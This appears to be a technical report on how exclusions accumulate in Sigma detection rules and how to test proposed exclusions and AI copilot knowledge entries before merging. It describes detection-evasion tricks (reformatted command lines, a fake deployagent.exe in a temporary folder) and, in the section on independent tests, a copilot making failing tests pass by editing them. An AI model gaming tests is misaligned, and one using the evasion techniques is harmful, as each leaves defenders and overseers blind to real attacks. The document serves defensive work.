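The imbalance is larger when counted by rule. Maintainers changed the exclusions of 559 rules, and 481 ended up with more exclusions than they started with, while 37 ended up with fewer, a ratio of 13 to 1. The number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth isn't just a result of the repository getting bigger. The median rule was 492 days old when it received an exclusion, so the growth doesn't come mainly from tuning new rules in their first few weeks.

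Of the 1,642 suppressions, 503 (31%) only added a value to an existing list, as the LSASS edit did. A tool that looks only for changes in a rule's structure would miss all of these. If a team's pipeline flags new exclusions for closer review by checking only for a new filter or a changed `condition` line, an AI assistant or a hurried engineer can unintentionally bypass that review by adding to an existing list.

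Most exclusions then stay in place. Of the 1,584 that the researchers could follow, only 203 had been removed by April 2026. Averaging the lifespans of those 203 would ignore the 1,381 still in place, so the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for both groups. By that estimate, 96.6% of exclusions last at least a month, 89.9% at least a year and 86.7% at least three years. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers may have counted the removal of a different exclusion from the same rule as the removal of the one they were following.

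For example, one rule alerts when a program loads a Windows library for handling shadow copies, the backup snapshots that ransomware tends to delete before it encrypts a disk. The rule collected 27 exclusions, and 24 are still in force. A maintainer replaced the other three with slightly different versions. In October 2022 the rule gained an exclusion for everything under `C:\Program Files\`, with a comment that users should replace that folder with the exact applications they run. Some users may have done so in their own copies, but the placeholder was still in the public version three and a half years later.

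### Why nobody removes them

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because they remove the alerts that would prompt their review. People review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing on one kind of activity. The rest of the rule still works normally, so there is no sign of a problem. Someone is also responsible for adding an exclusion when noise appears, but no one is responsible for removing it later.

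Of the exclusions that were removed, 52% were removed within six months and 76% within a year, and almost none after about two years. This is consistent with people catching bad exclusions while they still remember adding them.

But the same timing fits a more ordinary explanation, in which people quickly correct the faulty exclusions and the rest are fine. Defender still needs upgrades, so the scheduled-task filter should still be there after three years. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no information about the networks where the rules run, and so can't show whether any given exclusion is still justified. It presents its own explanation as an untested proposal.

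The study found no clear sign that maintainers pay more attention to the riskiest exclusions. Sigma rules carry labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 84 of the 329 techniques in the study appear on only one rule. An exclusion on such a rule is riskier because no other rule in the collection is there to catch what it misses. If maintainers managed exclusions by risk, they would presumably revisit these sooner. They had removed 8 of 71 exclusions (11%) on rules that were the only coverage for a technique and 175 of 1,268 (14%) on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

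This is weak evidence that risk makes no difference, because with only eight removals in the smaller group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Contributors also choose the labels themselves, and nobody checks them. For example, one rule about access to the Windows service database is labelled with the technique Application Window Discovery. Still, 63 exclusions remain in force on rules with no labelled backup, and nothing in the repository marks them.

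### Rules that widen and narrow

*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, an earlier analysis of the same history, seems at first to contradict the idea that rules only get narrower. Long and Evans studied the Sigma rules and Splunk's public collection. They split each version of a rule into its conditions, matched the conditions that consecutive versions shared, and classified the rest. They also had GPT-5 infer from the text whether each change was meant to detect more or to reduce false positives. In Sigma, it judged that 41.3% of the changes were meant to detect more and 30.2% to reduce false positives. Most of the others were meant to do both or were unclear.

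Among rules whose logic had changed, about 30% in Sigma and 26% in Splunk had gone in both directions. Some went back and forth repeatedly, and 58% of those in Sigma were still doing so when the data ended. One Splunk rule detects new local administrator accounts using two log events, one for creating an account and one for adding it to the administrators' group. Its maintainers kept switching between requiring both events and letting it fire on only one.

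The two findings are compatible, because a rule can widen without losing any exclusions. Maintainers usually widen a rule by adding to what it looks for and leave its filters alone. One Sigma rule catches well-known system tools that someone has renamed to disguise them. Whenever the maintainers add a tool to the watch list, they also have to exclude the tool's normal name, so the rule gets wider and its list of exclusions gets longer in the same edit. (By the definition above, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's test would probably count some of these edits as suppressions, since it counts new values in the exclusions but not in the watch list.)

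Long and Evans also report that when someone changed a Sigma rule's structure and the next version changed it back, the median time between the two changes was 114.5 hours. This figure covers only the 383 cases in which somebody reversed the edit, so it doesn't show that the community fixes bad edits within five days. An exclusion from 2021 that is still in place isn't counted, and this omission was the reason for the later study.

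Nobody has published a similar analysis of a company's own exclusions, and the results could differ. Sigma's maintainers respond to complaints from many organisations and don't know when any one of them stops using a program, whereas a company knows or could find out. But a company's analysts have to handle every false alarm themselves, which gives them more reason to add exclusions. The closest private evidence is in *Ruling the Rules*, where Vermeer and colleagues studied a random sample of 50 updates to a security provider's own network rules. They found that 36% made a rule more specific and 10% made one more general. Sigma's rules changed in the same direction, although the 36% includes rewrites as well as exclusions.

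Many companies that never write an exclusion themselves still get them, because they run public rules and each update includes the exclusions. An exclusion for one organisation's backup software also applies at organisations that have never installed it. Customers can't easily undo this. When the interviewees in *Alert Alchemy* disliked an outside supplier's rule, they could in practice only switch it off, because the next update would reverse any edit.

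None of these studies separates changes that people wrote from changes that AI systems drafted, so they give no direct evidence about copilots. If Dhananjeyan and Kumaran are right about the cause, a copilot that learns from closed alerts should make the imbalance worse, because it would propose additions faster and have no closed alerts from which to propose a removal. A team could also have a copilot check which old exclusions still match anything, a tedious job that might suit it better than it suits people. The researchers' suggestions include an expiry date on every exclusion.

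### Breadth and privilege

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose a way to decide which exclusions to review first, using only the text of the rule, because asking a team to review them all isn't much use when there are thousands and each had a reason. The method applies to exclusions based on a file path, of which they found 5,336. For each path, they determined whether it covers one file or a whole folder, and whether an ordinary program without administrator rights could satisfy it.

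The second property depends on small details. An exclusion for `C:\Windows\System32\csrss.exe` is hard to abuse, because only a privileged user can put a file there. An exclusion for any path that ends in `\Windows\System32\csrss.exe` looks just as strict, but an intruder can create folders with those names inside a temporary folder and run a program from there, so the study counts this version as open to anyone.

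The table gives the share of paths in each group, with examples from the invented company.

| | Names one file | Covers a folder or a broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Any program can satisfy it** | 50.5%, such as any path ending in `\deployagent.exe` (Proposal A) | 12.3%, such as any path containing `\DeployAgent\` |
| **Requires access to a protected folder** | 18.4%, such as `C:\Program Files\DeployAgent\deployagent.exe` (Proposal B) | 13.3%, such as everything under `C:\Program Files\` |

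The remaining paths fall outside these four groups. The researchers would start with the 657 paths (12.3%) that are broad and open to anyone. They consider the 18.4% that name a single file in a protected folder correct engineering and would leave them alone, so Proposal B passes. Proposal A belongs to the largest group, where an attacker can easily satisfy the exclusion but gets "a single filename rather than a region".

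That seems too favorable to Proposal A. The excluded path is narrow, but it applies to the parent process, so one fake `deployagent.exe` can run any encoded command without raising the alert. A team that adopts these criteria might reasonably ask for a justification whenever an ordinary program can satisfy an exclusion, at least for its most important rules.

The criteria don't cover a weakness in Proposal B. The privilege test measures how hard it is to imitate a trusted program, but some trusted programs will run any command they receive. An intruder who has taken over the company's deployment system can therefore run commands through the real agent.

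Exclusions based on command lines need a different approach because attackers can write their own command lines whatever their privileges. The study found 1,573 values in a broader category that includes command lines and registry data. It describes the values' length but does not rank them by risk.

If a rule is public, the intruder can read the exclusion and doesn't have to guess which name to use. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observed no attacks, so they neither looked for nor found evidence of attackers doing this. They do cite a 2024 experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used SIEM rules in a real company network.

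A pipeline can compute both properties without a language model when someone opens a pull request. It could flag Proposal A and suggest the full path instead. At least one Sigma maintainer has made this improvement unprompted, replacing three of five exclusions for bare file names such as `chrome.exe` with full paths and dropping the other two. A full path doesn't always solve the problem, because some programs install in a folder that the user controls, and anyone who can write to that folder can put their own file at the excluded path.

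The check also can't establish that the excluded activity is harmless, because that depends on the company's own network. It can't be applied to Proposal C, the knowledge entry, because that entry names no folder, file or server.

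## Testing a proposed exclusion before it is merged

A breadth check examines only the text of an exclusion. To find out whether the changed rule still catches attacks, a pipeline has to run it. Pipelines usually start with the checks that need the fewest resources. They confirm that the file is valid, apply any limits on breadth, and run the rule on sample records and then on stored logs. The most thorough pipelines also carry out an attack on a test machine and wait for the alert.

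Two proposed exclusions to the invented company's PowerShell rule show what each check can detect. Proposal A excludes any parent program named `deployagent.exe`, while Proposal B also requires the full path and a server name that begins with `APP-SRV-`.

### Syntax, field names and breadth

Both proposals pass the syntax check, which parses the file, looks for the required fields, and tries to convert the rule into the SIEM's query language.

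Many detection rules that don't work still pass validation. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a system that fills in templates to turn the findings of simulated attacks into Sigma rules. All 17 rules it produced were valid and converted for two different SIEMs. But when Maiorano loaded the rules for AI applications into a live SIEM, they fired on only 15 of 50 harmful prompts from one public collection and 7 of 50 from another. Rules from an earlier set of templates, which matched only keywords, had fired on none of the 50 prompts from the first collection. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) scored rules written by language models and also found that several models produced well-formed files with weak detection logic.

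A validator that knows which fields each log source supplies can also catch a misspelled field name. In an exclusion, this mistake is usually harmless because the filter matches nothing and the noise continues. But some SIEMs query their logs in SQL, where comparing a missing value with anything gives "unknown", and "not unknown" is still unknown. If such a SIEM treats the misspelled field as a missing value, a typo in Proposal A could stop the rule from alerting on anything.

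The next check is a limit on breadth. A pipeline could use Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's criteria to stop A, but suppose the company has no such limit and both proposals move to the next stage.

### Sample attacks and sample false alarms

The pipeline now runs the changed rule through must-alert tests and their harmless counterparts, must-not-alert tests, and reports which ones failed.

The harmless sample is easy to find because the company has 392. The attack sample probably dates from when someone wrote the rule. Suppose it is an encoded command started by Microsoft Word, which can happen when someone opens a malicious document. A and B both pass because neither filter concerns Word.

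A much worse exclusion would have passed too. An exclusion changes the rule's result only for records that match it, so testing with an attack record that is far from matching can't reveal a loss. Useful attack samples must meet most of the exclusion's conditions. For each condition in the filter, an engineer can write an attack that fails that condition and meets all the others, then add one attack that meets every condition. For Proposal B, this gives the last three rows below.

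| Encoded PowerShell command in the sample | Should it alert? | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real agent installs software on `APP-SRV-07` | No | No alert | No alert |
| Word starts an intruder's command on a laptop | Yes | Alert | Alert |
| A fake `deployagent.exe` in a temporary folder starts it on `APP-SRV-07` | Yes | **No alert** | Alert |
| The real agent starts it on a laptop | Yes | **No alert** | Alert |
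| The real agent starts it on `APP-SRV-07` | Yes | **No alert** | **No alert** |

A and B give different results for the fake agent and the laptop. B still misses the last row, in which an intruder sends commands through the real agent. Any exclusion based only on the program and the server would miss it too, because the harmless record has the same values in both fields. If the agent always runs the same few scripts, the team could add a condition on the command. Otherwise, the team must accept that it will miss this attack or keep getting the false alerts.

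Pairing an attack with a nearly identical harmless record is a good way to find out what a condition detects. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) did this for web attacks in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*. They built a compiler that turns published exploit code into detection rules, then took six exploits that inject a command or expression into a web request and sent each one again with a harmless value in place of the injected text. The rules that examined the injected text fired on all six exploits and on none of the harmless versions. The rules that examined only the page address fired on both the exploits and the harmless versions. The program path and server name in Proposal B are like the page address because they show where the activity came from but not what it was for.

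When an exclusion goes into an allowlist that several rules share, the pipeline should run the must-alert tests for all of those rules, because the others may all be more important than the one that prompted the change.

Recorded attacks are also a limited test because the next attack may look different in the logs. Splunk tests its published rules on recorded attack data, and when Shoaib and colleagues compared 30 of the rules on Splunk's recordings, all 30 passed. The researchers also recorded their own attacks on three other vulnerabilities that Splunk's rules cover, and the rules caught two. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a reminder that a rule's author often tunes it on the same recording later used to test it.

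### Variants of the same attack

In *You Cannot Escape Me* (2024), Uetz, Herzog and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could evade 292 Sigma rules that watch for suspicious programs starting on Windows. On a Windows 10 machine, they ran the command each rule describes and confirmed that the rule matched. Then they looked for another way to type the command that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any additional one.

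The team evaded 110 of the rules completely and 19 in part, or 44% in total. Another 51 looked evadable, but the team couldn't confirm it. Twelve rules were broken and didn't detect what they were meant to.

The tricks were simple changes, such as putting quotation marks that Windows ignores around an argument, leaving out `.exe`, reordering the arguments, or writing `--remote-name` instead of `-O` for the download tool curl. Another was writing the network address 127.0.0.1 as the single number 2130706433, which a computer reads as the same address.

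The rules date from February 2021 and the maintainers have fixed some since, so the 44% figure is not current. Still, testing a rule on one sample of an attack gives little evidence that it will catch other versions. PowerShell, for instance, accepts `-EncodedCommand`, `-enc` and `-e`, and a rule that recognises the full spelling may miss the short ones.

Testing an exclusion requires a second kind of variant. Uetz's team changed each command so that it no longer matched the pattern the rule detects. Someone abusing an exclusion instead changes the attack until it matches the filter, by choosing a file name, folder or account. A test set with only variants like those of Uetz's team would miss the fake deployment agent.

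Software can generate many of these variants. Shoaib and colleagues adapted 11 published evasion techniques to web requests and applied each to 10 exploits. Their rules caught 105 of the 110 variants. *GenTI* (2026), which uses a language model to write network intrusion rules, tests every candidate rule while drafting on malicious traffic, clean traffic and altered versions of the attack. It discards candidates that miss important samples or match too much.

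### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the company collects 30 attack records and the changed rule catches all of them. If the rule really misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it catches 30 in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So 30 clean results are still compatible with a rule that misses almost one attack in ten. Smaller test sets prove much less.

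| Attack records, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing each rule against one malicious sample, which is Fortuna's minimum, can reveal an exclusion that disables the rule completely, but it isn't enough to show that the rule catches most attacks.

Even the 9.5% figure is valid only if the records are independent and representative of the attacks the rule will face. Real test sets meet neither condition. Thirty spellings of one command, recorded by one engineer in an afternoon, tend to pass or fail together and may be worth little more than a single test. Teams also can't sample future attacks, so they use published ones, which rule writers have also read.

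An average miss rate also understates the risk from an intruder who knows about the exclusion. Perhaps only one attack in 1,000 would happen to come from a program called `deployagent.exe`, so Proposal A barely changes the average, but an intruder who knows about it can use that name every time.

### Backtests

In a backtest on the past 30 days of stored logs, A and B each cut alerts by 98%, from 400 to eight.

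A backtest does catch some bad exclusions. If someone had excluded every parent program under `C:\Program Files\`, the list of lost alerts might include several from programs unrelated to deployment, and a reviewer could ask why. But a backtest can only show losses that would have occurred during the period it covers, and stored logs contain very few attacks. Yang and colleagues found that 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks. At that rate, the 392 alerts would contain 0.04 successful attacks on average, so the backtest would probably include none that the exclusion could hide. Collecting 30 successful attacks would take about 300,000 alerts, which this rule would need more than 60 years to produce.

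A backtest therefore accurately measures how much an exclusion reduces alerts, but hardly measures the detections lost. Splunk's tuning mode works this way. It runs the rule on historical data, lists the field values responsible for the most alerts, and updates the projected reduction in alerts as the user switches exclusions on and off. The user can open sample events and can narrow an exclusion by requiring two values to match together. But the display doesn't show how many detections would be lost, although Splunk promises tuning "without missing true threats" in its documentation. Judging exclusions by projected reduction also favours broad ones like A, since adding a condition to a filter can never increase the reduction.

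Some AI products check their proposals against past investigations, which include verdicts as well as logs. *Prophet launches AI Detection Engineer for security teams* (Tarre, 2026) describes one such product, which tunes rules. This check could show that an exclusion would have removed an alert that an analyst judged to be real. But if an analyst or a copilot wrongly closed an alert as harmless, the check repeats the mistake.

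Labels from an outside source avoid this problem. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that writes rules to detect attacks on websites. The system runs many of its new rules on a sample of up to five billion real web requests a month, then looks up the addresses behind the matching requests in threat intelligence (lists of addresses used in other attacks). A rule passes if more than 70% of those addresses are known to be malicious. A team could use the same lookup to check whether an exclusion would hide alerts that involve a known malicious address. A match would be a strong reason not to merge the exclusion, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence that the exclusion is safe, since intruders often use addresses that nobody has reported yet.

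The team can also copy recorded attacks into the stored logs before it runs the backtest. The usefulness of the result then depends on which attacks the team chose.

### Simulated attacks from end to end

Tests on sample records and stored logs can miss recent changes, such as a software update that renamed a field or a server that stopped sending its logs. An end-to-end test checks for such changes by deploying the rule to a SIEM, carrying out an attack on a real machine and waiting to see whether the alert arrives.

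SCYTHE's *How to Continuously Validate Your SIEM Detection Rules* describes an open-source pipeline that runs tests whenever someone changes a rule. Each rule has a simulated attack that a person has confirmed should trigger it. In the first full run, 50 of 57 rules fired. The seven that failed included rules for credential theft and for intruders moving between machines, which the team had assumed were working. SCYTHE sells attack simulation, so it has a reason to stress such failures. It does not report how many failures had each cause, but its general list of causes includes renamed fields, changed log formats and tuning that accidentally excluded the real attack.

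In Maiorano's tests, rules that fired on 30 of 50 harmful prompts inside the program that generated them fired on 15 of 50 in the live SIEM. Maiorano attributes the drop to software that adapted the rules for the SIEM. A pipeline that tested only sample records could have reported the higher figure.

An end-to-end test can also correct a wrong guess about how an attack appears in the logs. Botelho (2026), in *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, had Anthropic's Claude write eight rules from an analysis of a malware file that nobody had run. When the malware then ran on a rented cloud machine, four of the rules didn't fire. Claude revised them until all eight did. The cloud resources cost about $0.36, so few teams could call the test too expensive. But Claude had used that malware to correct the rules, so the final result doesn't measure how well they would detect anything else.

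*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for rules written by language models. The system starts with an existing Sigma rule and drafts new rules for related attack techniques. Depending on the model, 95.5% to 100% of the drafts converted into SIEM queries, and a practitioner and an AI judge found 88.8% to 95.9% valid. When the researchers simulated attacks on a Windows 10 machine, at least 94.1% of the applicable rules detected them. For each technique, the system gives the model a working attack command from a public library. This may explain why the system did so much better than Claude did from the malware file, but it may also mean that the simulated attacks resembled the examples the model had used.

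For the deployment exclusions, a standard simulation of encoded PowerShell would trigger the rule under either proposal. If the test also puts a fake `deployagent.exe` in a temporary folder, the rule does not trigger under proposal A.

The test machine probably has a name like `TEST-WIN-01`, which proposal B's filter doesn't match. Every simulated attack on that machine would therefore raise an alert, and B would look safe even though the test never reached the exclusion. To test B properly, the company needs a machine in the test network with the real agent installed and a name that begins with `APP-SRV-`.

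### When one model writes the exclusion and the tests

Panther's AI includes unit tests in the pull requests it opens, which saves the reviewer work. But an error in the model's analysis may carry over into its tests. In Proposal A, a copilot might treat the agent as harmless wherever IT installs it, and add a must-not-alert test with `deployagent.exe` in a temporary folder. That test would pass, and it would make the exclusion's worst fault required behavior.

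Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect in ordinary programming. They gave five language models tasks from three standard collections and had each model write ten solutions per task. They kept one incorrect solution per task, chosen from those that passed at least half of the reference tests so that the faults weren't obvious. The models then wrote tests, and a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

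A model's tests detected about 14% of the faults when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check its own tests did not remove the disadvantage. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

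The tests written from the description did not run noticeably more of the code, and they often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the others did. This suggests that a model that has seen the faulty code often finds the right input but writes the wrong expected answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which the test written from a correct program expects "true" and the test written from the faulty version expects "false".

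All five models in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues were smaller or cheaper than the best available models, which would probably detect more. The evidence on model-written tests is also mixed. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even after the researchers supplied inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the correct behaviour. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while human-written tests caught 17.2%. But the models were given context retrieved for the task and the human tests were general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better testers under equal conditions.

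These studies tested programs, so their results may not apply to detection rules. RuleForge describes how one large company handles the problem for detection rules. One model writes both the rule and ten test requests for it, seven malicious and three harmless. Because the model sometimes labels its own tests wrongly, a rule passes with eight correct results out of ten, even if it misses two of the seven attacks.

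Garg and colleagues added a judge, a separate request for a Claude model to estimate how likely the rule is to miss attacks and how likely it is to match something that merely accompanies the attack. In a trial with 50 vulnerabilities, the judge's feedback led to the same number of good rules and 67% fewer false positives. Asking the model to rate its own confidence while it wrote the rule was useless, because the answer was always between 0.7 and 0.9. But the judge is far from reliable. Given one good rule and one bad rule, it scores the good one higher about 75% of the time. It may also favour the rule writer's output, because both belong to the same model family. At AWS, a security engineer still reviews every rule that passes.

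Tests that a rule's author would never think of can be especially revealing. Shoaib and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra the exploit code for 45 vulnerabilities, and each model wrote its rules in one attempt, without tools. Claude's rules detected 32 of the exploits and GPT-6 Astra's detected 31, while rules from the researchers' compiler detected 43. The researchers also ran every rule set on the logs of all the other attacks, which exposed errors that a test on the intended exploit alone would have missed. Claude's rules raised alerts for the wrong vulnerability in 37 pairings, GPT-6 Astra's in 31, and the compiler's in five. Most of the models' false matches occurred because some of their rules matched any page on a site.

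### Keeping the tests independent

The simplest precaution is to protect the existing tests. A copilot's account can have permission to add tests but not to edit or delete existing ones, and the pipeline can take the existing tests from the main branch instead of the proposed one. Otherwise, a copilot could make a failing test pass by changing the test, which may be easier than correcting the exclusion.

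The pipeline can test an exclusion by running each attack record through the old rule and the changed rule. If the old rule alerts and the changed one doesn't, the exclusion has lost a detection. This comparison doesn't need a model to supply the expected answers, which is the step where the models in Konstantinou's study seemed to go wrong. It works only with records of real attacks that the old rule detects.

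Someone still has to write those attacks. A red team (people who attack their own organisation to test its defences) could do it, or a model in a new conversation, given a description of the attack but not the exclusion. The near-miss cases in the earlier table depend on the exclusion's text, but a short script can produce them by changing one field at a time. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a related approach for ordinary software, in which an AI system writes tests for each code change to find faults in it. The early deployment found several important bugs. Engineers also reviewed 600 possible faults by hand to learn which kinds were false alarms, so a security team that tries this should expect some false alarms too.

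A team should also keep some attacks hidden from the copilot, because repeated attempts weaken any test. RuleForge drafts five versions of a rule and allows up to five revisions of each. If a bad draft had a 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one of 25 independent attempts would pass 93% of the time. Revisions of one draft aren't independent, so the real figure would differ. A copilot that sees which tests it failed is even more likely to pass without fixing the underlying fault. Hidden attacks prevent this as long as the pipeline reports only a pass or a failure and the team replaces the attacks from time to time.

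Several projects use one AI agent to check another. In *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026), one model drafts a Sigma rule and a second scores it and suggests corrections, in what the paper calls an "adversarial learning loop". Mitiga's *Turning an Attacker's Toolkit on Our Own Detections* describes agents that draft rules, look for faults in them and test them on real customer data, with people still involved. The tests on data are more valuable than the agents' review, because a second model that only reads the rule may repeat the first one's mistake about how the attack looks in the logs.

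infosecb's *Detection Testing & Validation*, a scale of maturity levels, argues that a team can safely let AI write rules by itself only if its AI can also generate and run tests that catch its own bad output. This is sensible as far as it goes. But one of its levels calls for AI-written tests "aligned to each new detection", and a test that follows the rule too closely is likely to share its faults. The tests should follow the attack.

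The test result should come from the SIEM, not from the copilot's summary, regardless of who writes the tests. NVIDIA describes an evaluation of AI-written detection rules that measured progress from records of the agents' actions and from sensor data, rather than from the agents' own claims. Security experts had reviewed the test environment, and every attack and detection test ran in it, so nobody could make a rule look better by testing it somewhere easier.

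With these precautions, Proposal A fails, and Proposal B fails only when an intruder sends commands through the real deployment agent to an application server. The pipeline can attach that failure to the pull request. Whether the company can accept the failure depends on how well it protects the deployment system and what else would raise an alarm there. The rule and its tests don't include this information.

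## Testing a change to the knowledge an AI assistant uses

Proposal C doesn't change the invented company's PowerShell rule but adds an entry to the copilot's knowledge: "PowerShell started by the deployment agent is expected." The rule tests can't assess this change, because the rule still fires 400 times a month. Only the copilot's verdicts change, so the company has to test the copilot.

### Why an entry is harder to test than an exclusion

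An exclusion either matches a log record or doesn't, but a knowledge entry has no effect unless the copilot retrieves it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that sees a stored lesson only if it decides to search for one. Even after the copilot retrieves C, the model has to interpret "expected", which could mean harmless or just common, and weigh C against the logs and any other retrieved entries.

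Like the earlier note about the support team's remote-access tool, C could affect alerts from other rules, such as one that fires when PowerShell reads login credentials from LSASS.

The same copilot can also give different verdicts on the same alert. Language models choose words partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero should make the output repeatable, but often doesn't when a provider hosts the model. Willison (2025) summarises an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab: providers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the output and varies with server load.

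Some systems vary much more than others between repeated runs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) repeated one set of 169 alerts in a simulated corporate network at temperature zero and got identical verdicts, but Gemini 4 with reasoning switched on wasn't consistent. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested tools that look for malicious instructions in add-ons for AI agents. The tools' overall scores were mostly stable over three runs, yet on one dataset two of them changed their verdicts on 57.4% and 64.3% of the items. A stable overall score therefore doesn't mean that the copilot will treat a particular attack the same way each time.

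### A test procedure

First, the company stores the entry as a file in the repository, with its scope, its owner and links to the evidence. The pull request then shows any change to the wording, and the pipeline can load the exact text under review.

Next, someone chooses past cases that the entry should affect and cases that it shouldn't. Each case needs the surrounding logs as well as the alert, because the copilot will search those logs. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built a test of this kind in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), replaying four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and hiding the correct answers from the agents.

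Their results also show why the company should first test the copilot without the entry. They tried five common ways of organising an investigation with GPT-4.1, and each one dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Newer models may do better, although the model in Canale's simulation, which removed about 90% of false positives, also hid 31% to 44% of the attacks it received. An attack that the copilot already dismisses can't show whether a new entry does harm, so most of the test attacks should be ones it currently escalates.

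The pipeline then runs the copilot on every case with and without the entry, several times each, and compares the verdicts case by case. It should load the other entries both times, as in real use. If the verdict on a known attack changes to "benign", the pipeline blocks the merge.

Suppose the company collects 60 cases and runs each one five times with the entry and five times without, for a total of 600 verdicts. Canale paid roughly one cent per alert for Gemini 4, so this would cost about $6, or more for a copilot that makes many searches. In the table, a case counts as benign in either condition if at least three of the five verdicts in that condition were benign. The narrow version of C appears below.

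| Cases | Number | Benign without the entry | Moved to benign by C | Moved to benign by narrow C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: the real agent installs scheduled software on an application server | 20 | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| Attack: a fake agent, or the real agent on a laptop | 10 | 0 | **4** | 0 |
| Attack: an intruder sends commands through the real agent to an application server | 10 | 0 | **6** | **1** |
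| Attack: the agent's PowerShell triggers a different rule | 10 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| Attack: no connection to the agent | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No case moved from benign to escalated. C raises the number of correct verdicts from 43 to 46, so a team that looked only at accuracy would accept it, even though it hides 12 attacks. C would look even better on an ordinary month's alerts, which are nearly all harmless.

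The separate groups show where the damage is. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built around language models, argues for judging groups of related cases because single cases are too fine a unit and one overall score is too coarse.

### Rewriting C with a narrower scope

The company could rewrite C like this:

```yaml
statement: >
  The deployment agent runs encoded PowerShell commands
  during scheduled installations.
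applies_to:
  rule: encoded-powershell
  parent: 'C:\Program Files\DeployAgent\deployagent.exe'
  server: 'APP-SRV-*'
use_only_if: The installation schedule lists this server at this time.
ignore_if: The command reads credentials, deletes backups or adds accounts.
owner: server-deployment
evidence: [closed-alerts.csv, installation-schedule]
```

Ordinary software checks the `applies_to` fields first, so the copilot never receives the entry when the program is a fake, the machine is a laptop or another rule fired. The model has to interpret the next two lines, so the company can't be sure how they will work without testing them.

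Narrow C helps with 13 harmless cases instead of 15 and hides one attack instead of 12. In that attack, the intruder sent a command while the same server was due for an installation. The pipeline blocks this version too. The company could require the command to match the script for the scheduled package, then test again.

### Telling a real change from noise

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for changes like these. The test counts only the cases whose result changed, and checks whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. For example, a change with eight gains and no losses passes, but one with five gains and three losses doesn't. C fails because it has 15 gains and 12 losses, and chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 35% of the time. Narrow C, with 13 gains and one loss, passes (p ≈ 0.001).

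A security team shouldn't let that passing result outweigh the known attack, because the test counts an attack and a false alarm equally unless someone sets a higher penalty for losses. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) counts each loss double, but narrow C would still score 13 − 2 = 11. With any fixed penalty, enough avoided false alarms can outweigh a missed attack.

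A strict rule has the opposite problem. Suppose the copilot wrongly closes any given attack once in 100 tries, with or without the entry. If the pipeline blocked every entry for which some attack had no benign verdicts in five runs before and at least one in five runs after, then with 40 attacks it would block a harmless entry this often:

1 − (1 − 0.99⁵ × (1 − 0.99⁵))⁴⁰ ≈ 0.85

Majority verdicts avoid most of these false blocks but can miss real harm. An entry that makes the copilot close a particular attack 30% of the time would change the majority verdict in only about 16% of tests. A reasonable compromise is to use majorities for the table, then run any attack with a new benign verdict another 20 times. Those 20 runs would produce an average of 0.2 benign verdicts at an error rate of 1%, and six at 30%.

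Running the copilot more times doesn't correct an error it makes consistently. When Tsegai and colleagues took the majority verdict from three investigations, the system dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

### Experiments on learned instructions

The closest experiment from security operations is *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), in which an AI system writes and revises its own guidance for judging alerts. The researchers used four types of alert from a large company's operations centre. For each type, the system learned from 100 past alerts and how analysts had handled them, and the researchers then tested it on 150 later ones. They accepted only guidance that caught every known threat among the 100. If no guidance met that standard, the alerts went to people.

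One revision closely resembles Proposal C. For alerts about access to login credentials, the system added an instruction to dismiss activity from trusted local software that met four conditions. Accuracy rose from 56% to 86%, but the guidance now missed two of the eight known threats. A later version reached 94% accuracy and missed one. The rule excluded both in favour of a version with 91% accuracy that missed none.

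On the later alerts, the copilot with the accepted guidance caught every threat in three of the four types. In the fourth, which covered suspicious programs, it caught 80.7%, compared with 77.3% for the same model without guidance. With two other learning methods, which aimed for accuracy and had no rule against missed threats, it caught only 49% and 58% of these threats, fewer than with no guidance at all.

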